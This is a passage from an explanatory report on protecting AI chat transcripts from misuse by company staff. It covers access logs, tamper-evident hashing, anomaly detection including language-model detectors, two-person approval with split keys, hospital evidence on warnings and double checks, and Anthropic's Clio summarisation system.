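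| Record of access | A log that reviewers can't suppress or change | The same |
| Exceptions to deletion after 30 days | A safety investigation or a legal duty | A flag from an automated system or a legal duty |

Suppose an engineer at a bank pastes code with a security flaw into Claude, and a classifier wrongly flags the request as preparation for a cyberattack. Under the June wording, an approved reviewer could open the conversation but not download it, if the flag was for potential serious harm. Once the reviewer saw the mistake, Anthropic would delete the text after 30 days unless it was part of an investigation. Under the later wording, the flag alone allows Anthropic to keep the text longer, and the page sets no limit.

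Anthropic says it keeps data longer only in "rare cases", but most flags can be wrong even when flags are rare, as in the example operation. Its separate page on covered models, updated in November, still gives the narrower exception for safety investigations, so customers can't easily tell which rule applies.

Anthropic dropped its promise about copying from the page, so a bank can no longer check there whether a reviewer can download its engineers' code. This doesn't prove that Anthropic changed its tools. It may have dropped the sentence because investigators sometimes need to export evidence, for example to give to the police.

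Anthropic also published a technical white paper on the threats it had considered and its privacy controls. According to *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* (2026), by the research firm Forrester, the paper is in Anthropic's online Trust Center and covers when data is kept beyond 30 days. The help page referred to the paper in July, but Anthropic had removed the references by 23 October, which doesn't show that it withdrew the paper.

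Neither version of the help page specifies whether reviewers can search for a named customer, how much of a conversation they can read after it is flagged, or whether software masks names. The later version also allows for kinds of access that it doesn't describe, which could include emergency access. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) announced customer-controlled storage, which may soon make some customers less dependent on these rules.

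## Can access logs catch and deter misuse?

However tightly a company restricts access, staff will sometimes open conversations outside their usual limits, such as when an engineer searches for a faulty conversation or a reviewer uses emergency access at night. Access logs let someone examine these cases afterwards. They can expose a reader who snoops repeatedly, and a hospital trial suggests that a quick warning stops most snoopers from doing it again. They work badly against someone who looks only once, and worse against someone who misuses transcripts they were assigned.

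### What to record

The access log at the University of Michigan Health System grew by more than 4 million entries in one week, according to *Explanation-Based Auditing* (Fabbri and LeFevre, 2011). Each entry recorded the time, the employee's ID, the patient's ID and a code for the action, such as viewing lab reports. Opening a record once can produce several entries. In a sample from another hospital system, printed in *Measuring Collaboration Through Concurrent Electronic Health Record Usage*, one worker generated six in eight minutes on one patient's record. At six entries per opening, the example operation would produce six million entries a month.

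An audit trail should let an investigator search by staff member or by record. *eHealth Cloud Security Challenges* lists three basic questions: which records a given person opened, who opened a given record, and which login attempts failed. The second question matters most when a user complains.

Four fields are too few for transcripts. The log should also include the case that justified opening the conversation, the reason the reader typed, how much they opened and which masked details they revealed. It should include searches even when the reader opens nothing, because a reader could learn from the results list alone that her husband has been asking about divorce. For hospitals, *Adoption and Effectiveness of AI-Based Anomaly Detection for Cross-Provider Health Data Exchange* (Hoang, 2026) recommends adding context such as the employee's role, the hour and the number of days since the patient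 went home. The equivalent for a transcript is the number of days since the case closed. A reviewer who goes back to a conversation three weeks after dismissing it should have to explain why.

The log should not contain the text of the conversation, or it becomes a second place from which someone can steal it.

### A log that shows tampering

Suppose the administrator who runs the log wants to protect a friend, reader 212, by changing one entry. A tamper-evident log can let others detect the change, although it can't stop him from making it. It relies on hashes, short fingerprints that software calculates from text. The same text always gives the same hash, changing one character gives a completely different one, and nobody can feasibly find a second text with the same hash.

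In a hash chain, the software calculates each hash from the new entry and the previous hash. The hashes here are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| Entry | Text | Calculated from | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:02, reader 87 opened transcript A | Entry 1 | 4c1e |
| 2 | 09:05, reader 212 opened transcript B | Entry 2 and 4c1e | 9a07 |
| 3 | 09:11, reader 340 opened transcript C | Entry 3 and 9a07 | e3b8 |

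If the administrator changes "212" to "215", entry 2 no longer produces 9a07. He can replace 9a07 with the correct new hash, say 51d2, but then entry 3 no longer produces e3b8, so he recalculates that hash too and gets 07fc. The chain is now consistent from end to end even though entry 2 is false, and only someone who had kept a copy of e3b8 could detect the change.

The company therefore has to keep the newest hash somewhere the administrator can't change it, such as with an outside auditor. The auditor should also keep the number of entries. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a log for biosecurity software, explains that the beginning of a valid chain is itself a valid chain, so deleting the last entries leaves no broken link. Handing over a hash and a number takes almost no effort and doesn't expose any conversation. The administrator can still rewrite entries added since the last handover,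 so hourly handovers are much safer than monthly ones.

*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) assumes that whoever runs the log may be dishonest. That assumption is sensible for an AI company, which might want to hide an embarrassing incident. The design requires at least one honest outside auditor. Auditors must compare the hashes they receive, in case the company shows different logs to different people. They must also keep asking for proof that the log has not been altered, because tampering is detected only if someone checks.

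With a simple chain, proving that one entry is in a log of 80 million might take 800 megabytes of data. Crosby and Wallach combine hashes in pairs, and keep pairing the results until a single hash covers the whole log. A proof needs only the hashes along one branch of this tree, about 3 kilobytes.

A log may not be protected from the people who run it. Amazon's commercial logging service, CloudTrail, produces hashes for its customers' logs, but *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) points out that customers must still trust Amazon, so the hashes don't help in a dispute with Amazon. Anthropic has promised a log that its reviewers can't suppress or change, but that promise doesn't establish whether the people who run the log could.

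Even a perfect access log records only the access that goes through it. If an engineer reads transcripts directly from the database, the review tool's log will be intact but won't show that he did. One solution is to encrypt the transcripts and release the key only after the system has logged the request.

### Opened, but for what reason?

The log can prove that someone logged in as reader 212 opened transcript B at 09:05. It can't prove that she shouldn't have.

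Fabbri and LeFevre used a hospital's other records to look for reasons why staff had opened patients' files. If Alice had an appointment with Dr Dave, that explains why he opened her file, and if a nurse works with him, that explains why the nurse opened it too. Their software found an explanation for more than 94% of about 4.5 million openings. The hospital could then concentrate on the rest, which still numbered up to 270,000.

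An AI company could probably explain a larger share of accesses, because the records a reviewer opens should match a list of assigned cases, and those an engineer opens should match a list of reported faults. But some explanations would also cover misuse. In one of Fabbri and LeFevre's examples, Dr Dave opened Alice's file because he had opened it before, a reason that would excuse every look a snooper took after the first.

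### Rules and false alarms

Suppose the example operation still has a search box, so its five dishonest readers can make their 200 improper openings among the month's million. The company can't investigate a million openings by hand, so it needs a way to choose which ones to investigate.

The simplest way to catch misuse is to have software raise an alarm when a reader breaks a set rule, such as opening a transcript without a case, or when the reader and the user share a surname or home address. Such rules are cheap, and a manager can explain them to an accused reader, but they are crude. A surname rule would catch a wife who looks up her husband but miss an ex-wife who has gone back to her own name. It would also raise constant false alarms for a Vietnamese-speaking reader called Nguyen, by far the most common Vietnamese surname.

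Rules can look much better in a test than they would at work. Hoang tried some on 500 invented sessions in hospital records, 99 of which contained planted anomalies. The rules found all 99, and about 85% of the alarms were real. That implies roughly 17 false alarms among the 401 proper sessions, or about 4%. At the same error rates, the example operation would get about 44,000 false alarms a month. Fewer than one alarm in 200 would be real, because improper openings would be far rarer than anomalies were in the test.

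A better alarm would have the same problem. Suppose it catches 90% of improper openings and wrongly marks only 1% of proper ones:

| | Openings a month | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Improper | 200 | 180 |
| Proper | 999,800 | 9,998 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,178 |

Under 2% of the alarms are real. Checking every alarm for ten minutes takes about 1,700 hours, or the work of nearly 11 people. An investigator who finds nothing wrong in 55 of every 56 cases will probably start to check them less carefully.

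The alarms become much more useful when the company counts them by reader. An honest reader who opens 2,000 transcripts gets about 20 false alarms. A dishonest one gets about 56 alarms, because 36 real ones are added to the false ones. If false alarms fell at random, a company that investigated only readers with more than 40 alarms would almost certainly find all five offenders and would rarely investigate anyone else. In practice they don't fall at random, and Nguyen might have 200. Even so, it is easier to investigate a dozen unusual readers than 10,178 openings. Counting doesn't help catch a reader who looks up her husband once, because she would have only 21 alarms that month instead of 20.

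### Comparison with colleagues

Google has used a more sophisticated comparison since 2018. *Facade* (Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues, 2024) explains that ordinary detectors were no use to Google because they raise too many false alarms. If a company logs 10 million events a day, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% produces 10,000 false alarms a day.

Facade describes each employee by their close colleagues, such as the people who share their manager or review their code. It describes each document, database table or internal web page by the people who recently opened it. It then scores how badly the two descriptions match. The score is high if, for example, a maps engineer opens plans for a new phone that normally only hardware staff read. Facade learns from ordinary activity and artificial mismatches, so Google doesn't need records of past crimes to train it. Facade also combines each person's unusual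 actions over a week, which works far better than judging each action separately.

Google tested Facade on its own logs. Fifteen employees volunteered to spend two weeks looking for sensitive information outside their normal work, on subjects such as unreleased devices and AI research. If investigators had examined the ten people Facade ranked most suspicious each day, they would have found three or four of the 15. That is impressive in a company of more than 100,000 employees, but 11 or 12 volunteers would have gone undetected. A reader who looks up only an ex-husband would probably be harder to find than these volunteers, who were deliberately exploring unfamiliar material.

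Facade would need changes before it could monitor a review queue. It evaluates access to a document by who opened it before, and its training data excludes first openings because they have no history to compare. Most transcripts may have only one human reader, so the company would have to compare readers by language, topic or type of case instead.

Facade also ignores unusual events when several people with similar colleagues do similar things at about the same time, on the usually correct assumption that they share a business reason. The assumption fails if a whole team is stealing data, as Coinbase's customers alleged of TaskUs. Kantchelian and colleagues acknowledge a more basic limit: Facade can't detect misuse that looks like a person's everyday work. Google relies on other defences for that.

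### Random checks, decoys and notice to users

A company could instead examine 1% of openings at random. For a reader who makes 40 improper openings a month, the chance that at least one falls in the sample is 1 − 0.99<sup>40</sup>, or 33%. Over a year, the chance rises to more than 99%. For a reader who makes only one improper opening, it is 1%. These figures assume that the person checking recognises any improper opening in the sample.

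Checking the random sample of 10,000 openings a month takes about as much work as checking the alarms, but the sample will include only about two improper openings on average, compared with 180 among the alarms. However, readers can't learn how to avoid the sample, and it can reveal kinds of misuse that nobody wrote a rule for. Over several years, it would also give the company a fair estimate of how common misuse is. A small random sample alongside a targeted alarm therefore seems better than either alone.

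Decoys produce far fewer false alarms. The company could invent a conversation, attribute it to a famous actor and leave it where a search would find it. Nobody has a work reason to open it, so even one opening justifies asking questions, although an engineer testing the search tool might find it by accident. Decoys can catch readers who are looking for celebrities or something to sell. They won't catch the woman who wants only her husband's chats. They may also miss a reader bribed to close flags on a gang's conversations, because the gang can tell him which phrase to look for, and an invented scam message won't contain it.

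A user may know things that no log contains, such as that the staff member who opened his conversation is his ex-wife. In most of the known cases at technology companies, a person raised the alarm, so it makes sense to give users the information they need to do the same. In 2011 the US health department proposed letting patients see the names of everyone who had opened their electronic records. Fabbri and LeFevre warned that such lists would be long and full of strangers, so they wanted each entry to give the reason for the access.

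Naming the staff who read a conversation is a bigger problem for AI companies than for hospitals, because some users have just lost their accounts for threatening people. A company could instead tell users when and why staff opened their conversations, and let them ask whether a particular person was involved. It would also have to delay some notices to avoid alerting a user planning an attack that someone had read his plans. With up to a million notices a month, mostly to people whose harmless chats a classifier had flagged by mistake, the company would get many complaints. That may make companies reluctant to send notices, but it hardly justifies not telling users.

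### The hospital trial

The strongest evidence that monitoring can change behaviour comes from *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees' Unauthorized Access* (Jiang, Culbertson and Bai, *JAMA Network Open*, 2022). Between January and July 2018, a monitoring system at a large academic medical centre identified 444 medical staff who had opened, without permission, the records of patients they were not treating. The hospital e-mailed 219 of them, chosen at random, on the night of the offence and sent nothing to the other 225.

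| | Warned by e-mail | Not warned |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 219 | 225 |
| Offended again by the end of July | 4 (2%) | 90 (40%) |
| Further improper openings | 4 | 326 |

This effect is very large for one e-mail and too large to be chance, and random selection makes it unlikely that the two groups were already very different. The article's title describes the trial as "nonrandomized", although selection was random according to both its text and the trial's registry entry. The methods section also includes a sentence about comparing Medicaid costs, which seems to belong to another study. These are signs of careless editing, but they don't change the counts.

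The sample e-mail in MedPath's copy of the trial's registry entry, *The Effectiveness of Email Alerting on Reducing Employees' Unauthorized Access*, named the patient and the date, said the privacy office was investigating a potential breach, and demanded answers within five days. The trial therefore tested the effect of telling staff within hours that someone had noticed their access and expected an explanation. A vague monthly message about privacy might achieve much less.

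There are other reasons for caution. The trial covered one hospital, and its sponsor, Protenus, sells this kind of monitoring. *On-the-Spot Intervention 95% Effective in Reducing Healthcare Employees’ Unauthorized Access to PHI* (2022) identifies one of its three authors as the company's chief executive and co-founder. The monitoring system also counted the repeat offences, so anyone who responded to the warning by borrowing a colleague's login would appear to have stopped. Everyone in the trial had already offended, so it can't show whether monitoring deters first offences.

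Of the 326 further openings by unwarned staff, 313 involved the same patient as the first offence. This suggests that most of these people were keeping track of a particular person, perhaps a relative or colleague. Accepting "she had opened it before" as an explanation would therefore be dangerous, because it would excuse 96% of the repeats.

An AI company would need to limit this e-mail to the clearest cases, such as an opening without any assigned case. In the example operation, an e-mail after every alarm would wrongly accuse each honest reader about 20 times a month, and soon nobody would take the messages seriously. Jiang and colleagues counted only openings that the hospital later confirmed as breaches, and they don't say how many false alarms it had to sort out. A warning is also a poor response to a reader who works for a foreign government, because it would reveal which of their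 searches the company had noticed and give them time to leave.

The evidence on first offences is weaker. *Deterrence approach on the compliance with electronic medical records privacy policy* analysed 303 survey responses from staff at a large Taiwanese medical centre. Those who thought punishment was more certain or more severe were more likely to say they intended to follow the privacy rules. Stated intentions are an unreliable guide to what people do when no one is watching, but the result is consistent with the trial.

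### Language models as detectors

A language model might find misuse that a fixed rule would miss, because it can review a reader's whole month of activity together with their case notes and shift pattern. It might also investigate alarms that would otherwise take 11 people to investigate.

In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) tested the second idea in a simulated company modelled on Google's published infrastructure. A language model that sorted security alarms removed 90% of the false ones, but it also dismissed 31% to 44% of the real attacks it was given. If the same rates applied to the example operation, the 9,998 false alarms would fall to about 1,000 and the 180 real ones to between 101 and 124. About one alarm in ten would then be real, and one or two people could check them all, but the company would lose roughly a third or more of the misuse it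 had already detected.

The losses fell when fixed rules sent the most serious alarms directly to people and limited which others the model could close. In one set of simulations, a system of this kind using Google's Gemini 4 found 61% of attacks with about six false alarms a day, and the model wrongly dismissed none of the 25 attacks left to it. In a second set, the system found 57% and the model dismissed four. But the system found only 17% of attacks when they were of types that Canale had held back during tuning. On real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, the systems in the study detected the activity of a team playing the attackers only once when limited to ten false alarms a day.

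Using a model to search the log itself has worked less well. Alghamdi, Layeghy and Portmann (2026) tested this in *LLMs for Zero-Shot Threat Detection via Structured Risk Indicators*, using CERT, a widely used dataset that simulates office workers, a few of whom steal files or sabotage systems. One language model rated short stretches of activity for signs such as copying to USB sticks, and a second decided which stretches were malicious. The best version found 94% of the malicious stretches, but 49% of its alarms were correct.

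That rate is higher than the example alarm's largely because 46% of the test material was malicious. A detector that flagged everything would have been right almost as often, and the figures imply that this one flagged about 86% of the harmless stretches. The test was hard in one respect, since all the harmless activity came from the offenders themselves, close to their crimes. The models were also small, open and much weaker than the best now available. Still, Alghamdi and colleagues say that a smaller share of alarms would be correct in a realistic stream of mostly harmless activity.

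Results depend heavily on the choice of model. *OrgForge-IT* (Flynt, 2026) compared ten models on 51 days of simulated office life. Eight received the same score for their final verdicts, but they flagged anywhere from 2% to 81% of innocent employees in an earlier period, before anyone had done anything wrong. All eight also accused an employee named Chris, whose account an attacker had used after tricking him over the phone. Only two models, Devstral 2 and Claude Opus 4.6, worked out that Chris was the victim. In a review firm, a similar mistake could get someone fired for what a colleague did with their login. The simulation contained only three offenders, though, so the ranking could easily change with different ones.

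### Can anyone explain the alarm?

An employer that suspends a reader because a model raised an alarm should be able to explain why. *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?* (Angdembay, November 2026) examined one way to do this.

The detectors in the study learn to predict written records of ordinary working days and give high scores to days they predict badly. To explain the scores, researchers look for patterns inside the model that are more active on days of misuse. They then remove those patterns and measure how much the model's predictions worsen. They compare this with the effect of a control change that is as similar as possible but leaves the patterns in place. If removal has a bigger effect than the control, the patterns seem to matter.

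There is more than one reasonable way to measure "similar". Angdembay calculated how far the measure would have to shift, in the least favourable direction, for the result to disappear. In 33 of 34 runs with seven language models, a shift of at most 18% of the distance between two standard measures removed at least 58% of the effect, or reversed it. Random shifts of the same size usually left the effect almost unchanged, so a researcher who made only the ordinary checks would have thought the explanation was sound.

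The scores also partly depended on who the worker was. In one test, the detector's score included how well it predicted details such as the worker's place in the organisation and simulated personality. When Angdembay counted only the worker's activity, the detector got much better at telling an offender's days of misuse from the same person's normal days, rising from 0.68 to 0.85 on a measure where 0.5 is no better than guessing. So a reader could look suspicious just for having an unusual job.

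The study didn't test explanations that a chatbot might write in ordinary language, which could be better or worse than the ones it did test. But an employer doesn't need to rely on either kind. It can use the model to decide which accesses to investigate, then base any accusation on the log, for example that a reader opened a particular transcript at 09:05 and had no case that required it.

### Invented offices

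The evidence for most of these detectors comes only from tests on simulated people. Researchers use simulations because real access logs are private and companies rarely know which entries are improper. *Enhancing healthcare information security through VAE-driven anomaly detection in EHR access patterns* notes that tests on real audit logs are rare in medicine too.

Simulated offenders may be unrealistic, but simulated honest workers are probably the bigger problem. Kantchelian and colleagues argue that the honest workers in CERT are much too predictable, because software generated their behaviour by drawing at random from fixed patterns. Real employees change teams, cover for sick colleagues and open the wrong file. A detector that has never been exposed to such behaviour may raise few false alarms in the laboratory but far too many at work. *Chimera* (2025) tried to create a richer simulation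 by having language models play the staff. According to Flynt, existing detectors that averaged 0.99 out of 1 on CERT averaged only 0.83 on *Chimera*.

None of these datasets simulates people whose job is to read a hundred strangers' conversations a day. An AI company would learn more by having trusted staff secretly open conversations in its real system to test its detector, especially if it also counted how many honest readers the detector flags.

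## When is a second person's approval worth its cost?

If a reader opens a conversation improperly, an investigator checking the log will find out only after the reader has read it. A two-person rule can prevent this, because a colleague has to agree before the reader opens the conversation. But a company that applies the rule to everything must either pay many approvers or accept approvers who barely look at the requests. The rule is worth its cost for a few rare and dangerous actions, and for very few of the 50,000 transcripts that staff in the example operation open each day.

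### Approval, double judgement and split keys

People use "two-person rule" for three arrangements that protect against different things.

One kind of approval comes before access and protects users from snooping. Suppose a reviewer wants to search for a user by email address. A colleague sees the address, the reviewer's reason and the case number, then allows or refuses the search without needing to read the conversation.

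Another safeguard is double judgement, in which two people read the same conversation and each decides what to do about it. If a bribed reviewer labels a scam message as fiction but the other reviewer labels it as fraud, the flag stays open. This protects the scammer's victims but slightly reduces the user's privacy, because one more person reads the chat.

With a split key, the company encrypts the transcripts and divides the key among several people, so that none of them can decrypt anything alone. Software normally enforces the approval step, and an administrator who controls the software may be able to switch that step off. He still couldn't decrypt transcripts protected by a split key, because he would lack part of the key.

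### How to split a key

The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard method in 1979. Suppose the key is 11, although real keys are far larger numbers. The company picks another number at random, here 5, and uses the line f(x) = 11 + 5x. It does all the arithmetic modulo 17, which means dividing each result by 17 and keeping the remainder. It then gives one point on the line to each of three people:

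- Ana gets f(1) = 16.
- Ben gets f(2) = 21, which leaves 4.
- Chloe gets f(3) = 26, which leaves 9.

Any two points determine the line, and the key is the line's value at x = 0. Ana and Ben see the value change from 16 to 4 in one step, which is −12, or 5 modulo 17. Going back one step from Ana's point gives the key, 16 − 5 = 11. Ben and Chloe also find a step of 5, and going back two steps from Ben's point gives 4 − 10 = −6, which is 11 modulo 17. Ana and Chloe are two steps apart, and the change from 16 to 9 is −7, or 10 modulo 17, so each step is 5 and they get 11 too.

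From her share, Ana knows only that the key plus the step equals 16. The key could be 0 with a step of 16, 1 with a step of 15, or any of the other 15 possibilities. The company chose the step at random, so all 17 are equally likely and she learns nothing about the key from her share, whereas half of a password would make the rest much easier to guess.

Since any two shares are enough, the company can still decrypt when one person is ill. It can also require three people by using a curve that takes three points to determine.

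When a key is split between two people, the computer that combines their shares ends up with the whole key. If that key opens every transcript, one approved request could expose all of them, so each transcript needs its own key. Splitting the key also doesn't ensure that anyone examines the reason for a request, because the second person can enter a share as carelessly as they can click "approve".

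### From nuclear weapons to the NSA

Dale Meyerrose, a former US intelligence official, says in Big Think's *Pity The Honest System Administrator*, "We've had a two-man rule ever since we had nuclear weapons." The US Navy adopted two-person control of its encryption keys after one of its officers, John Walker, sold keys to the Soviet Union.

Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, copied about 1.5 million documents and gave some to journalists. In June 2013 the agency's director, Keith Alexander, told Congress that about 1,000 system administrators, most of them contractors, had the same kind of access (The Washington Times (2013)). Sampson's *This is how the NSA plans to stop the next PRISM leak* reports that Alexander announced a two-person rule for copying data to portable devices. The NSA soon extended the rule. Schneier's *NSA Implements Two-Man Control for Sysadmins* quotes a report that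 an administrator could access or move key information only with another administrator present, and that entering the server rooms took two people. The agency had about 15,000 sites to fix.

The NSA was slow to introduce two-person access to its data centres and machine rooms. The DoD Inspector General's *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016) found that the agency had only partly done so. The auditors saw unlocked server racks and other sensitive equipment at three of the four sites they visited. In 2019 the NSA's own inspector general still found rooms without proper two-person controls (Defense One, 2019).

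An AI company can build approval into a single review tool, which is easier than adding it to thousands of doors. But if engineers can also reach the database directly, they can bypass that approval.

### When the customer gives the approval

Some cloud services ask the customer to approve access by the provider's staff. Microsoft calls its version Customer Lockbox. Suppose a law firm reports a broken mailbox, and a Microsoft engineer can't fix it without looking inside. The engineer requests access, stating the support case and how long the repair should take. A Microsoft manager and then someone at the law firm must approve the request. If the firm refuses or doesn't answer within 12 hours, the engineer gets no access. If it agrees, access ends after the time requested, four hours at most, and a log available to the firm records what the engineer did. The same process covers conversations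 with Microsoft 365 Copilot, the company's AI assistant.

The firm is a good approver because it knows whether it asked for help, and a dishonest engineer can't easily recruit an accomplice there. But it has to pay for a plan that includes Customer Lockbox and switch the feature on. Otherwise, Microsoft's engineers need only internal approval, according to guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate.

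A similar service for Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, covers the OpenAI models that Microsoft hosts and gives customers four days to answer a request to see their data. Microsoft does not ask them in some emergencies, when it investigates a security or abuse incident, or when an authority makes a legal demand for the data. So customers can stop an engineer from reading their prompts to fix a fault, but not a reviewer who suspects them of running a scam. An exception for abuse is hard to avoid, because a scammer would refuse the request.

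For flagged prompts, Microsoft uses internal approval instead. Its privacy documentation for these models says human reviewers must be authorised employees, must look up prompts by request ID from secured computers, and need temporary access approved by a team manager. This is practical because AI models normally review the flagged prompts first, and people step in when the automated review isn't confident enough or isn't available. The documentation doesn't specify whether one approval covers a single prompt or a whole afternoon's work, which greatly affects how much staff time the approvals take and how much protection they provide.

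Google Cloud's *Overview of Access Approval* describes a comparable service for Google's business customers. In an urgent outage, Google Cloud may approve a request automatically and log the approval, except for customers on certain plans with stricter controls. Customers can also require each approval to be signed with an encryption key they manage.

### How much misuse would approval stop?

Suppose the example operation keeps its search box but requires a colleague's approval before a reader can open anything outside their assigned work, and the five dishonest readers still make 200 improper requests a month. If approvers grant 90% of those requests, the rule stops 20 a month.

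A reader who gets a refusal may ask again. If a different approver considers the request independently, the reader has a 99% chance of getting approval within two attempts. The software should therefore show approvers any earlier refusal.

Refusals are also useful as evidence. A reader who makes 40 improper requests a month can expect about four refusals, and the chance of getting none is 0.9<sup>40</sup>, or 1.5%. If someone investigates every refusal, even approvers this careless would probably expose all five readers within a month. This assumes that approvers' lapses are independent. If they all accept "threat assessment" as a reason, a reader who types it every time may never get a refusal. A reader who makes only one improper request has a 90% chance of having it approved.

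Who chooses the approver matters just as much. If readers choose their own, the five can approve each other's requests and the rule won't stop them. If the software picks at random from the other 499 readers, the chance of picking one of the four accomplices is under 1%. On average, fewer than two of the 200 requests would go to an accomplice, so carelessness would be a much bigger problem than collusion.

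Choosing the approver at random works only if most of the possible approvers are honest. Coinbase's customers allege that team leaders and managers at TaskUs took part in the theft. If that is true, a company would be safer choosing approvers from its own staff than from the contracting firm's. The approver compares the request with the case record, so they don't need to speak the user's language. A team of only three Welsh readers could therefore use an approver from outside the team.

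### What hospitals have learned from double checks

Many hospitals require two nurses to check a drug before a patient receives it. A review of 13 studies, *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama, Maddox and colleagues, 2019), found insufficient evidence that double checks reduce errors or harm.

Only three of those studies were of good quality, and one of them measured only how often nurses followed the rule. Another linked double checks to less than half the odds of an error. In the third, researchers planted mistakes in a simulation with 43 pairs of nurses. In the double-check group, 33% caught a wrong dose, compared with 9% in the single-check group. For a wrong drug, the figures were 100% and 54%. The differences are large, but with so few pairs the dose result could be chance, and the two groups handled different drugs. Koyama and colleagues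 also say that checks fail when each person relies on the other or when a junior nurse doesn't correct a senior one.

The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), an American non-profit, thought the review too pessimistic. Its *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them* argues that all seven studies that tested the effect found fewer errors with double checks. That reading seems generous, since in one of the studies nine of the ten errors made under double checking still reached the patient. ISMP is more persuasive when it advises hospitals to reserve double checks for a few high-risk tasks and to have each person check without knowing the other's result.

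Westbrook, Li and colleagues observed 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses at a children's hospital (*Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, 2021). The hospital required a double check for 3,563 of the doses, and nurses nearly always did one, but only 36 of these checks (1%) were independent. In most of the others, one nurse shared information that could influence the other. The required checks made no significant difference to errors. When nurses chose to do a check that the hospital didn't require, the odds of an error were 29% lower. Nurses may check more carefully when they have a reason to, but careful nurses may also be the ones who choose to check.

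Later evidence gives little support to blanket rules requiring double checks. Konwinski, Steenland and Miller (2024) studied a children's intensive care unit that dropped most of its mandatory double checks, and found no difference in errors or harm. The study covered 37,968 doses, and a double check took 9.7 minutes on average, compared with 1.94 minutes for a single check (Patient Safety Solutions). In a simulation described in *Opioid Room of Horrors*, staff typically completed only one of the seven steps in a double check.

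Training doesn't help if nobody is free to check. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a Malaysian neonatal unit that retrained its nurses and wrote a standard procedure. The share of dose calculations that a second nurse checked fell from 79% to 5%, mainly because nurses couldn't find a free colleague or didn't want to interrupt one. An American imaging service added the check to a pause that staff already took before each procedure, and provided training and regular feedback. Two-person checks of its infusion pumps rose from zero to 90% and caught four programming errors.

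*Medical error in neonatal units*, an Italian survey of 89 units, reports one result against selective checking. Units that double-checked only high-risk drugs had six times the odds of reporting frequent errors as units that double-checked every drug. But the units reported their own errors, the uncertainty range for that figure was about 2 to 19 times, and units with many errors may have introduced selective checks in response.

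All this research concerns honest mistakes. A dishonest reader writes the reason for her own request and may attach a real case number, so she should be harder to catch than a nurse who has misread a label. But having to ask a colleague may deter her from trying. The hospital studies can't measure that effect, because people don't choose to make honest mistakes.

The approver should open the case record and decide whether it justifies the request before reading the explanation from the staff member who made it. The company should also send approvers some invented bad requests, which would show how many they approve and give them something to find. ECRI, an American patient-safety organisation, notes that people who rarely find mistakes during double checks come to question the value of the checks.

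### The cost for the example operation

Approving all 50,000 daily openings at 30 seconds each would take about 417 hours, or 52 eight-hour shifts. If 2% of openings fall outside readers' assigned work, approving only those 1,000 would take just over eight hours. But 30 seconds is optimistic if the approver has to examine the case record. The checks that Westbrook and colleagues timed averaged 6.4 minutes.

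| What needs approval | Requests a day | At 30 seconds | At 6.4 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every opening | 50,000 | 52 shifts | 667 shifts |
| Openings outside assigned work | 1,000 | 1 shift | 13 shifts |

At the slower speed, approving every opening would take more people than reading the transcripts does. Thirteen approvers for 500 readers is affordable, and the company could need fewer if it first found out why readers open so many transcripts outside their assigned work.

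The cheaper rule covers all 200 improper openings, because all are outside the reader's assigned work. It should also keep approvers more alert. Under either rule, approvers receive about ten improper requests a day. If every opening needs approval, those ten are spread among 52 people working at the faster speed, so each sees about one a week among thousands of proper requests. If only the exceptions need approval, one person sees all ten, which make up one in every 100 requests that person reviews.

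Neither rule prevents misuse of assigned transcripts.

### Which actions need a second person?

A second person's approval is most clearly justified when a reader searches for a user by name, email address or account. Readers rarely need such a search to work through a queue, but they do need one to find a husband, an ex-wife or a dissident. The approver should see which open case the search belongs to, and the software should reject the request if that case concerns a different user.

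Bulk export is rare in ordinary review, and one bad decision can expose thousands of people. Half an hour spent reviewing a request to export 10,000 transcripts is less than a fifth of a second per transcript. The approver should check how many conversations the task needs and where the copy will go.

Revealing the identity behind a masked account is also worth a second person's approval, because it links an anonymous confession to a known person. Requiring approval for every masked place name would be excessive, since a reviewer might need to see several in a single case. A record of each reveal is probably enough.

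The approval rule needs a faster version for emergencies. A reviewer trying to stop a man who is driving to someone's house with a gun can't wait 12 hours for an answer. The software could alert a colleague on duty and open the conversation if nobody replied within two minutes, and someone could review the access afterwards.

Two reviewers should independently judge a serious flag before it is closed, because the reader already has access to the conversation and the risk is a wrong decision. If 1% of the day's flags, or 500, are serious, a second reading at just under five minutes each would take 40 hours, or five shifts. If a gang had bribed five of the 500 readers and the software chose both reviewers at random, the chance that both had been bribed would be about one in 12,500 for any given flag. The second reviewer must not see the first one's label, or the check will resemble the ones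 that made no difference in the children's hospital. If the two disagree, the flag should stay open until a more senior reviewer has read the conversation.

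## How far can human reading be replaced?

Even if a company assigns cases at random, logs each time a transcript is opened and requires approval for exceptions, a reader can still misuse the transcripts in their own queue. The surest way to protect those transcripts is to give people fewer of them to read. Companies can have software summarise conversations in bulk, let AI models do the first review, or process conversations where staff can't see them. All of these reduce human reading, but someone still has to handle appeals, suspected child abuse and the hardest cases.

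### Summaries of many conversations

Some staff only want to know what people generally use a chatbot for, so they don't need to see individual conversations. Anthropic built a system called Clio for them and described it in a December 2024 paper.

Suppose a user asks Claude whether her landlord, Mr Okafor of 12 Mill Lane, can keep her deposit. Clio works roughly like this:

1. A model reads the conversation and summarises what the user wanted, under instructions to leave out identifying details. It might write "asked about getting back a rental deposit".
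2. Software turns each summary into a list of numbers, so that summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers, and groups the ones that lie closest together.
3. A model reads samples from each group and writes a title and description, such as "Help with disputes between tenants and landlords".
4. Clio discards any group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
5. A model checks the remaining descriptions and removes any that could identify someone.
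6. A model sorts the groups into broader ones, such as "legal questions", which staff can browse.

Clio counts accounts as well as conversations because one woman might have 200 chats about her own lawsuit. If the minimum were 50 accounts (an invented figure), Clio would discard a group that contained only her chats.

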